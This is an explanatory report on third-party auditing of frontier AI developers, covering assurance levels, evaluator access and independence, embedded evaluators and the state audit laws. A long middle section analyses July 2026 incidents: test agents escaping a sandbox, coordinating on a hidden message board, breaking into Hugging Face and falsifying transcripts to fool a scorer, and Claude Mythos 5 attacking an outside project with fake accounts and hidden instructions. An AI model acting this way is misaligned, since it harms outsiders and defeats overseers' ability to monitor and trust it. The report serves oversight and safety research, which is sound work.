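The assurance level measures how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusion. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a high level is not a good grade for the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels, which differ in how much auditors can see and how much they trust the company.

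| Level | Duration | Access | Example of a conclusion | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, including its written reasoning; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | "We found no evidence that this system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks." | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
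| 2, moderate | Several months or more | Some access to the models' internals; samples of logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | "We reproduced the company's tests, and it followed its release rules." | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any system or decision | "The company has no undisclosed training runs above the agreed size." | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
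| 4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | "The company kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat." | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a leading developer, so the shortage of qualified auditors is probably a bigger obstacle than the price.

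They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all advanced general-purpose AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, but that level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if companies and others soon invested heavily in the methods. Level 4 borrows from arms control because its purpose is to convince a party that expects the company to cheat, such as a rival government.

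The biggest practical difference is between levels 1 and 2. At level 1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other industries would not call this an audit. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first examples. If the payment assistant's auditor read the approval policy and tested the assistant for three weeks but never opened the log, that would be level 1 work, and the report would omit the nine payments made without approval.

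### What each kind of access reveals

Auditors can have three main forms of access to an AI system, which they can combine. They can send queries and read the answers, examine the model's internals, or talk to the company's staff and read its records.

| Access | What auditors can learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether the model can do something dangerous, and how it behaves in the scenarios they try | Why it behaved that way; what safeguards and monitoring surround it in the company |
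| The model's internals | Signs that it recognises a test or has a hidden tendency; how it behaves when they alter it | How the company uses it and who may override its safeguards |
| Staff and records | Earlier incidents, how people made decisions, and whether safeguards work as described | Faults that nobody in the company has noticed |

Testers with query access often cannot send enough queries. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), researchers often share a single connection with a query limit. Suppose four teams share a limit of 200 test conversations a day, and each gets 50. A team needs 1,609 attempts for an 80% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand behaviour at least once, which would take 33 days, longer than most testers get before a release.

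More queries would solve only part of the problem. Albert Ziegler leads AI work at the security company XBOW and tests unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. In 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese news report based on CNBC's coverage, Ziegler explains that queries can show whether a model can perform a dangerous task. To judge whether the whole system is dangerous, evaluators may also need its instructions, tools, permissions and security controls, and the logs of what it tried to do. Even then, they might miss a serious risk that appears only under a combination of conditions they never trigger.

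Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that outside evaluators need to understand a model's internals to uncover latent risks. In AuditBench, however, tools for reading internals gave mixed results. The investigator using them was weak, but the results suggest that access to internals is of little use to an auditor without good tools and the skill to use them. The argument for access is stronger when a model may be behaving well only because it recognises a test.

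Access to staff and records is probably the most valuable of the three for checking claims about a company. The METR employee who spent three weeks inside Anthropic found weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its own agents, which nobody could have found by chatting with Claude. Apollo Research notes that some of the worst risks could arise inside the company long before release, when a misaligned model might sabotage its successor. Apollo has an interest in saying so, since it is becoming an embedded evaluator itself, but its point about timing is hard to dispute. Tests of the finished model could not have caught the summer's incident at OpenAI, which METR later investigated, because it arose much earlier in development.

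Deep access also creates a risk of leaks, and an auditor that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored company devices, and that only some of the team see the most sensitive material. There is also software that lets each side keep its secrets from the other during a test, but by January 2026 Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried it only on small systems that were not in use.

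### Who pays, who chooses and who may redact

An auditor who depends on a company's money has a reason to judge it leniently, as the case of Enron's auditor showed. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, avoid relying on a few clients, and wait before moving to or from a job at a developer. At level 3, they require the money to come from someone other than the audited company. Philanthropy is one alternative, and METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. However, donors have their own views and may stop giving.

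Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for it. This investment could help end the shortage of auditors. But Accenture also helps companies and governments adopt AI, so it benefits when customers trust the models it evaluates. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the developers they assess. The amount of other business Accenture does with Anthropic therefore matters to anyone relying on its findings.

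A company that chooses its own auditor can also keep looking until it finds a lenient one. Anthropic still chooses its own, but it proposed a remedy in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic wants a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to developers, to prevent "evaluator shopping".

Somebody also has to check the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises this issue about the evaluations that developers promised to the White House. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from a rule requiring accreditation. But Brundage and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They want a nonprofit body with government-approved standards that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They would leave most of the auditing to private organisations because governments struggle to hire and keep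 enough experts.

Redaction is harder to settle because some information should stay secret. For example, a report that explains exactly how to get past a safeguard against bioweapons would help people who want to make them. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow a developer to redact material only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only within a time limit. A developer could still use the intellectual property exception to hide many embarrassing facts.

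A reviewer can limit the damage from redactions by disclosing what it has seen. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR discloses that it read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of its report, read a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each conclusion that depends on non-public evidence, and it includes a separate section on redactions. Readers still can't see the five passages, but they know how many there are and that someone outside the company has read them. An auditor could also state whether the hidden material makes the company look better or worse.

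### Evaluators inside the company

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) calls on every leading developer to give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trains them. Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent, since some supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. As Anthropic's chief executive, he committed the company to the plan without waiting for its competitors.

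One argument for having evaluators work inside a company is that they can notice what the company's own disclosures leave out, however long those disclosures are. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access, and the team will publish its risk assessments (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz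 (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Critics object most strongly to the comparison with banks. Julie Andersen Hill, an expert on banking regulation and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, points out in the Chinese report that a bank supervisor can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force management changes or, in extreme cases, close it. The evaluators in Amodei's plan can only investigate and report. Hill thinks that if a company chooses the evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore them, they look much like an internal compliance department, which the company could set up without anyone's permission.

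Ziegler confirms that evaluators have no veto, but believes they can force a company to make an informed decision by putting on record a risk that the developer missed. This constrains the company if the record becomes public or if a court might later read it. Hill also concedes that stronger powers are no guarantee, since bank supervisors have failed to prevent major collapses and are often accused of being too close to the banks.

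*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) criticises METR mainly for having too many personal connections. It also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to decline the work. Other critics distrust evaluators for their politics or philosophy. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a major danger.

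A shortage of experts doesn't remove the conflict of interest, but it is the best defence of METR. Very few people know how to do this work, and most of them have met each other. Excluding everyone with friends at a developer might leave auditors who can't tell a serious flaw from a trivial one. The AI Evaluator Forum makes a more convincing suggestion, which is that companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and views, and let them publish their disagreements. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by also working with Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

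Karpf (2026) questions in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei (2026) partly answers this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by including embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. Unlike the voluntary arrangement, a law could stop a company from dismissing its evaluators.

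Until such a law exists, the evaluators' only real power is to publish, so the terms on redaction and dismissal matter more than the number of desks they are given. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have protection from retaliatory lawsuits, funding that continues after an unflattering report, and direct contact with the board. Nobody knows how well the present arrangements would survive a finding that threatened a major release, because the METR team has been inside Anthropic for less than two months.

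In the meantime, a customer such as the company that uses the payment assistant could require its vendor to report promptly when an evaluator leaves the developer of the underlying model, loses access or has a finding redacted. None of these events would prove that the model is unsafe, but each would be a good reason to stop relying on the assistant's last audit before it expires.

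## The July 2026 incidents: what testing and outside investigation showed

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. That month, Claude Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders during a test at UK AISI. Nobody had asked for either attack. Both organisations were measuring hacking skills, so they ran the models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

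### Two months of warnings

OpenAI ran its tests in sandboxes, closed environments with no direct connection to the internet. The agents could install software from an internal package server that they all shared. OpenAI describes in its August 2026 technical report how agents had been misusing this server since the spring.

| Date | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | During training, agents with tasks they could not complete left files on the server. Others began using it to exchange notes. | Work continued. |
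| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the server. Around this time, an internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access. | Work continued. |
| 26–27 June | Agents in a hacking test gained administrator access to the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test. | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. |
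| 4–6 July | Heavy use by the agents brought the server down, and responders discovered the break-in. | OpenAI rebuilt the server with tighter rules. |
| 7–8 July | Hacking tests resumed. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet again and started a new message board. | The tests continued. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face and copied private data and code. | Hugging Face shut them out. |
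| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to credentials stolen from Hugging Face. | OpenAI stopped the tests. |

The alert on 27 June was the best chance to prevent the attack. The monitoring tool worked, and the responders correctly identified both the test and the message board. But in early July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or understand its significance. They treated the break-in as a server fault and fixed it. The agents still had the same tasks and tendency to look for ways around obstacles, and they soon found another way.

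OpenAI learned of the attack about a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). When Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer.

OpenAI now has AI models reading its agents' written reasoning during training and testing. It believes this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for, and it doesn't report how many false alarms the monitors raise. Someone must also stop the run for an earlier alert to help.

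### Tasks that nobody had solved

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. In OpenAI's attempts, 198 of these tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

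Some of the 198 may just be very hard. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into through the intended flaw. If that also holds for the tasks, at least 70 of those that models had "solved" could not have been solved as intended. Either the estimate is too high or some models obtained the flag by another route. OpenAI's scorer would not have detected the other route because it didn't check how an agent had obtained the flag.

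OpenAI gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its customers get, and these agents were more likely to join the message board. The effect of a larger budget is hard to separate from the effect of an impossible task, because an agent with a solvable task stops when it finishes, while one with an impossible task can keep looking for other methods until its budget runs out.

Training had also rewarded this kind of persistence. In one task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the interface had no control for this. The agent took over the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident and found that such behaviour had become more common as training went on.

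Test designers can prevent much of this by confirming that each task has a solution before they run it ten thousand times. They should also give the agent an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human about the cheating or the attack. None did so, and one agent noted that there was no user to tell.

Testers should still keep some impossible tasks, because customers will set them too. Someone will eventually ask the payment assistant to pay an urgent invoice while the payment service is down. Testers should include that scenario deliberately and count "I couldn't pay this" as a pass.

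### The research model and the product

OpenAI also tested what difference its normal safeguards would have made. With the software and instructions from its products, the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by more than 99%. A second model, which reviews risky actions before they are executed, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and does not give the number of runs.

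The results are good evidence that a bare model can behave much worse than the product built on it. A customer who read only about the incident would overestimate the danger of OpenAI's coding tools.

But the results offer little reassurance about the model that did most of the damage. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI used the research model in its research environment, in a system made up of an unfiltered model, a sandbox and some monitoring. That system failed, and an audit that covered only products would not have examined it.

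### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR to investigate during its own inquiry. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July but returned twice in August, for a total of six days. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its analysis.

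OpenAI chose the dates under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with METR on seven questions. The questions were which models took part, what instructions they had, what the agents did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response, its planned repairs or how training had produced the behaviour. The 27 June decision to let the run continue fell within the dates, but none of the questions covered it.

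OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public. METR's private draft quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the published version. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. It states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. It also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgement calls about drafting and redaction. Any evaluator who hopes to be invited back has the same incentive.

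The evidence improved a great deal between visits. On the first visit, METR received about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the break-in. To check whether the set was complete, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those to its transcripts. A larger check by OpenAI indicated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

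For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board, which brought the total to about 1,300 after duplicates were removed. METR repeated its check with 100 new messages and linked 99 of them to an agent in the set. That result puts the upper confidence bound on the missing share at about 4.7%. METR's estimate that the agents in the set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity is a reasonable best guess, but the lower bound from the sample alone is only a little over 95%. Some transcripts also had gaps, so METR estimates that it could read just over 90% of the activity.

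### Analysis by one of the models involved

The investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days because many were millions of tokens long. They delegated most of the work to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.

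The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, which METR had review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the submission.

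GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out that the model deliberately misled the investigation. METR noticed no lies but doubts it would have caught them. It also thinks the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

Future investigators could reduce the risk by having a model from another company repeat part of the analysis. They could also plant a few altered transcripts and count how many the analysis agents find, as researchers did with planted faults in AuditBench. Without such a count, readers can't easily judge how far to trust a report that no cases were found.

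### When the transcripts are false

A transcript normally shows which commands an agent ran and the output they returned. In at least 96 of METR's transcripts, or about 7%, some of these entries were false. The agents had found a way to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another, or to insert made-up output.

They wanted to deceive the test's automated scorer. Within hours of finding each other, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check their transcripts for cheating. It didn't, so they could have received full marks by submitting the flags.

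All the false entries that METR found were small, obvious trials, such as a command that should have printed one word but returned another. The count of 96 is a minimum, because the search missed some known cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. METR can't rule out larger falsifications that left no trace. It considers them unlikely because it would also expect to see attempts of middling skill, and it saw none. This argument is reasonable, but it is weaker if the better methods appeared suddenly.

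METR found the false entries only on its third visit. An earlier search for deception had missed them. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, METR would have treated every transcript as genuine in its report.

The two published accounts also seem to conflict. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of agents' actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given it. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different log, or if OpenAI was referring only to attempts to rewrite earlier entries, which METR never saw succeed. The reports do not resolve the conflict, because METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and checking that report's claims was outside METR's scope.

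In this case, the system under investigation altered the records. Auditors usually worry that the company will do this, but the risk also matters for audits of any agent that can run code. The best protection is a second record that the agent can't reach. METR had two partial ones, the contents of the message board and Hugging Face's own account of the attack. For the payment assistant, the bank's statements are that second record, as long as the assistant can't edit the copy the auditor receives.

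### What the investigation supports

| Conclusion | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. | Over 70,000 messages and files, matched with transcripts; AI classification of who attacked | Strong for the scale, less so for the exact numbers |
| Agents knew the attack was outside their task. | Many direct statements in their reasoning | Strong that it was common; no reliable rate |
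| Most agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked. | AI classification of 100 transcripts, which METR had no time to inspect closely | Moderate |
| Agents rarely tried to hide from people. | AI searches of the transcripts | Weak, since subtle cases are the hardest to find |
| OpenAI's safeguards and repairs are adequate. | None; out of scope | No support |
| The agents attacked no other companies. | None, beyond targets that helped them reach Hugging Face | No support |

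The two reports differ most on the third row. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR's classifier found an interest in the scorer in 97 of the 100 transcripts and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. When limited to one main motive per agent, it labeled about 60% of the agents as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or records. METR's account better fits the fact that the agents could already generate the flags. But the motives overlap, and records of other agents' attempts could have served both.

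The difference affects what testers should fix. Hiding the answers better would have helped if the agents were trying to get them, but it would have done nothing if the agents already had the answers and were trying to fool an imagined grader.

Neither report includes the full prompt that started the runs, which Forlini lists as OpenAI's main omission. METR says, however, that the instructions allowed the agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail, so the agents had clear notice that they were cheating.

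### Reproducing the behaviours

In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) studied whether alignment tests could have predicted the incident. They divided it into four behaviours, built a simplified copy of the environment for each and ran each model 64 times per behaviour.

| Behaviour | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving files on a shared server | Complete a spreadsheet using online files that the agent can't reach | The Chinese model GLM 5.2 tried to get around the block in all 64 runs and left files in 7. |
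| Asking other agents for help | Analyse a data file that is missing | Rare across the models tested |
| Sharing ways around restrictions | Solve an impossible hacking task after seeing other agents' notes | Large differences between models |
| Using a shared method to reach outside systems | Solve a hacking task whose solution is on a simulated Hugging Face | Attempts to cheat in nearly every run |

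Small changes to the model or prompt had large effects. GLM 5.2 reasoned about the other agents in 2% of runs on the third task, while its successor, GLM 5.3, did so in 92% and often then shared what it had found. On the second task, requests for help became much more common when the researchers added one sentence telling the model it had been trained to collaborate. OpenAI had trained its research model to work with other agents, so the low rates for ordinary models probably understate how readily that model would ask for help.

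GLM 5.2 would have scored fairly well on a test of honesty. In the spreadsheet task, it expressed concern about inventing data in 47 of 64 runs. It expressed reservations about hacking in only two runs, and went ahead both times.

On the second task, some agents also attacked the test itself. They broke into the commercial service that hosted the sandbox, read the scoring code and concluded that asking for help would raise their score. They then asked for help, even though this was the misbehaviour under study. Slocum and colleagues excluded these runs from the rates. This was necessary for a fair measurement, but it means the rates omit some of the most alarming behaviour in the experiment.

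Next, the researchers built an automated auditor on top of Petri and gave it little more than a general description of each behaviour. It brought out all four, but the second took far more attempts than the others and used most of the computing power. To reduce this, the researchers ran the audits in waves and had another model read each wave and suggest ideas for the next. This cut the computing power needed for an 80% chance of success by a factor of 2.2. If every attempt uses the same computing power, a behaviour that would normally take 1,609 attempts would take about 730.

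Slocum and colleagues conclude that testers can bring out a wider range of misbehaviour with more computing power. Their results support this for behaviours already described, although the evidence for the better search method comes from one behaviour in one model. But they admit that their manual reproduction succeeded only because they knew what to look for, and that standard tests don't measure most of these behaviours. More computing power would not have helped a team that had never thought to test whether agents leave each other notes.

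OpenAI could have got that idea from its own training records. Its agents were leaving notes in recorded training runs in May, and one of its teams had noticed. Reading such records for anything strange probably takes less work than asking experts or models to imagine new behaviours. Automated auditors could then search for the conditions that make each behaviour worse.

### Small acts by many agents

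Even a perfect measurement of the four behaviours would have understated the danger, because no single agent had to show all four. Suppose each behaviour appears in one run in 1,000. If the behaviours are independent, a single agent has a one in a trillion chance of showing all four. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If even 10,000 run at once, each behaviour has a 99.995% chance of appearing at least once, which may be enough to complete the chain when agents can build on what others leave behind.

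A test with 64 runs has a 94% chance of missing a behaviour that rare. Even if the testers saw it, they might ignore it, since leaving a stray file on a server looks trivial. Scoring each transcript separately can't show that the next agent will use the file as a message board.

The behaviour also spread among agents. METR estimates that about 20% of the agents active on the board were working on the Hugging Face attack before one of them showed that a key step worked. The share then rose quickly to more than 90%. An agent's failure rate therefore depended on what other agents had already done, so no test of an isolated agent could have measured it.

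Some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though this was likely to ruin their own tasks. Other agents recruited them to do so, sometimes with considerable pressure. A tester who assumed that each agent cared only about its own score would not have predicted this behavior.

Test designers need to treat a shared server as part of the scenario. For ordinary measurements, each run should have its own copy of the server, which the testers delete afterwards. This keeps the agents apart and the runs independent, as the usual statistics require. To learn what agents do together, testers should run a separate group test and judge the outcome for the whole group. If a company uses 50 copies of the payment assistant that share a notes folder, the group test should include that folder.

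### The UK institute's incident

During a hacking exercise at UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 targeted an open-source project that was not part of the exercise. The model submitted a malicious change to the project, created several fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the change, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions.

In a November 2026 follow-up study, Järviniemi and colleagues tested how much evidence it would take to stop the model. In long sessions, software periodically replaces a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation.

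With about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in every run, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%). The explicit prohibition worked much better than facts that should have led the model to the same conclusion, but 12% is still far too high when the target is a real person.

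The researchers then built 100 simulated hacking exercises and tested eight models on them. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. In the runs where a model did not try, they examined its reasoning to find out why.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
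| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but the two scores are not equally reassuring. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it saw practical difficulties, so it might attack if doing so were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right reason, but it may also have recognised the test. The newer Claude models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in 2% of runs.

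Another reason GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret is that in 89% of runs, the model correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might behave differently on the real internet, but its attacks still broke the rules of the simulated exercise.

UK AISI was investigating a failure in its own test, and this study focuses on the model's part in it. The institute is sharing the transcripts with METR for independent review, which sets a good precedent for a body that usually examines others.

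### Containing dangerous tests

A test that removes a model's safeguards needs a stronger sandbox, because the sandbox must also prevent what the safeguards would have stopped. OpenAI's sandbox relied heavily on a package server that most people would have considered a convenience. Before such a test, someone should list everything the agent can reach, including services that can fetch things on its behalf, and assume that the agent will break into each one. OpenAI is now adding a second, separate layer of network controls so that a single failure doesn't let the agent out.

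Monitors should judge what an agent does and not accept its explanation. Mythos 5 was also involved in a similar incident at Anthropic. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged that behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning would have seemed to justify it. A simple rule that raises an alarm whenever an agent creates an account on a public website would not depend on the model's reasons.

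Finally, somebody must be ready to stop the test. OpenAI's new procedure requires staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. That rule would have stopped the run after the 27 June alert, because the responders had already confirmed that the activity was real.

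## What laws and agreements require of audits

OpenAI wrote its own 30-minute rule, and as of December 2026 no law requires an outsider to check that its staff follow it. Illinois will be the first American state to require outside audits of leading AI developers, starting in 2028. California and Virginia have instead focused first on the auditors themselves. Six companies have told the White House they will each hire an auditor by the end of 2026.

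| Law or agreement | Who it applies to | What outsiders examine, and when | Who sees the results | Can a bad result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks and reports, every year from 2028 | The company; officials and the public get a redacted version | No |
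| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Nothing; the laws require disclosure but no audit | Not applicable | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | Nothing, unless a developer chooses to hire an auditor | Whoever the contract allows | No |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody yet | Nothing; the state is studying how to license auditors | Not applicable | No |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it and offer models with "systemic risk" | The model's risks, alongside the company's own tests | The EU's AI Office | Only if the European Commission acts |
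| White House accord | Six companies | Whether the company's controls work; no date for finishing | A committee of the company's board | Only if the company decides to stop |

### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but it requires audits only for those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), it had passed the state's Senate by 52 votes to 5 and its House by 110 to 0.

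From 1 January 2028, these companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they test for catastrophic risks, respond to them and consider them in release decisions. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

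From the same date, each company must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid notes or copies. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The Act does not require the auditor to test a model.

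The company has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. State officials have a clear right only to the redacted report, so they may know less about the company than its auditor does. But another clause exempts unredacted copies from public records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some.

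The Illinois Act limits the audit to compliance with its section on frameworks and transparency reports. The 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents is in a different section, so an auditor could find full compliance at a company that reported an incident a month late, unless the company's own framework also promised to meet the deadline. Some summaries suggest a broader audit. For example, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations.

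An attack like the one on Hugging Face might not count as a reportable incident. Most of the Act's definitions require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. Another definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such deception and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents falsified records during a test of hacking skills, so lawyers could probably argue for or against applying that definition.

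A company commits an offence if it fails to follow its own framework, and an audit report could give the state's attorney general evidence of this. An unfavourable audit is not an offence in itself. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that needs an audit, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The same limits apply to a company that skips the audit, so fear of bad publicity will probably matter more than the fine.

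From 2027, the Act bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a form listing its names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and paid a fee. This is the one situation in which the Act makes it illegal to operate a model, so a developer can keep operating its model even after a very bad audit.

### California, New York and Virginia

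California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also make large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three state laws very similar apart from the Illinois audit. Levi and colleagues note a few differences in detail, such as the deadline for reporting an incident, which is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Advocates had pushed for audits in the two earlier laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, but neither law kept them.

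On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors. One of them, AB 1405, sets up a state registry. Nobody may offer or conduct an AI audit without registering, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. According to a CalMatters summary of the bill, the state can investigate alleged violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

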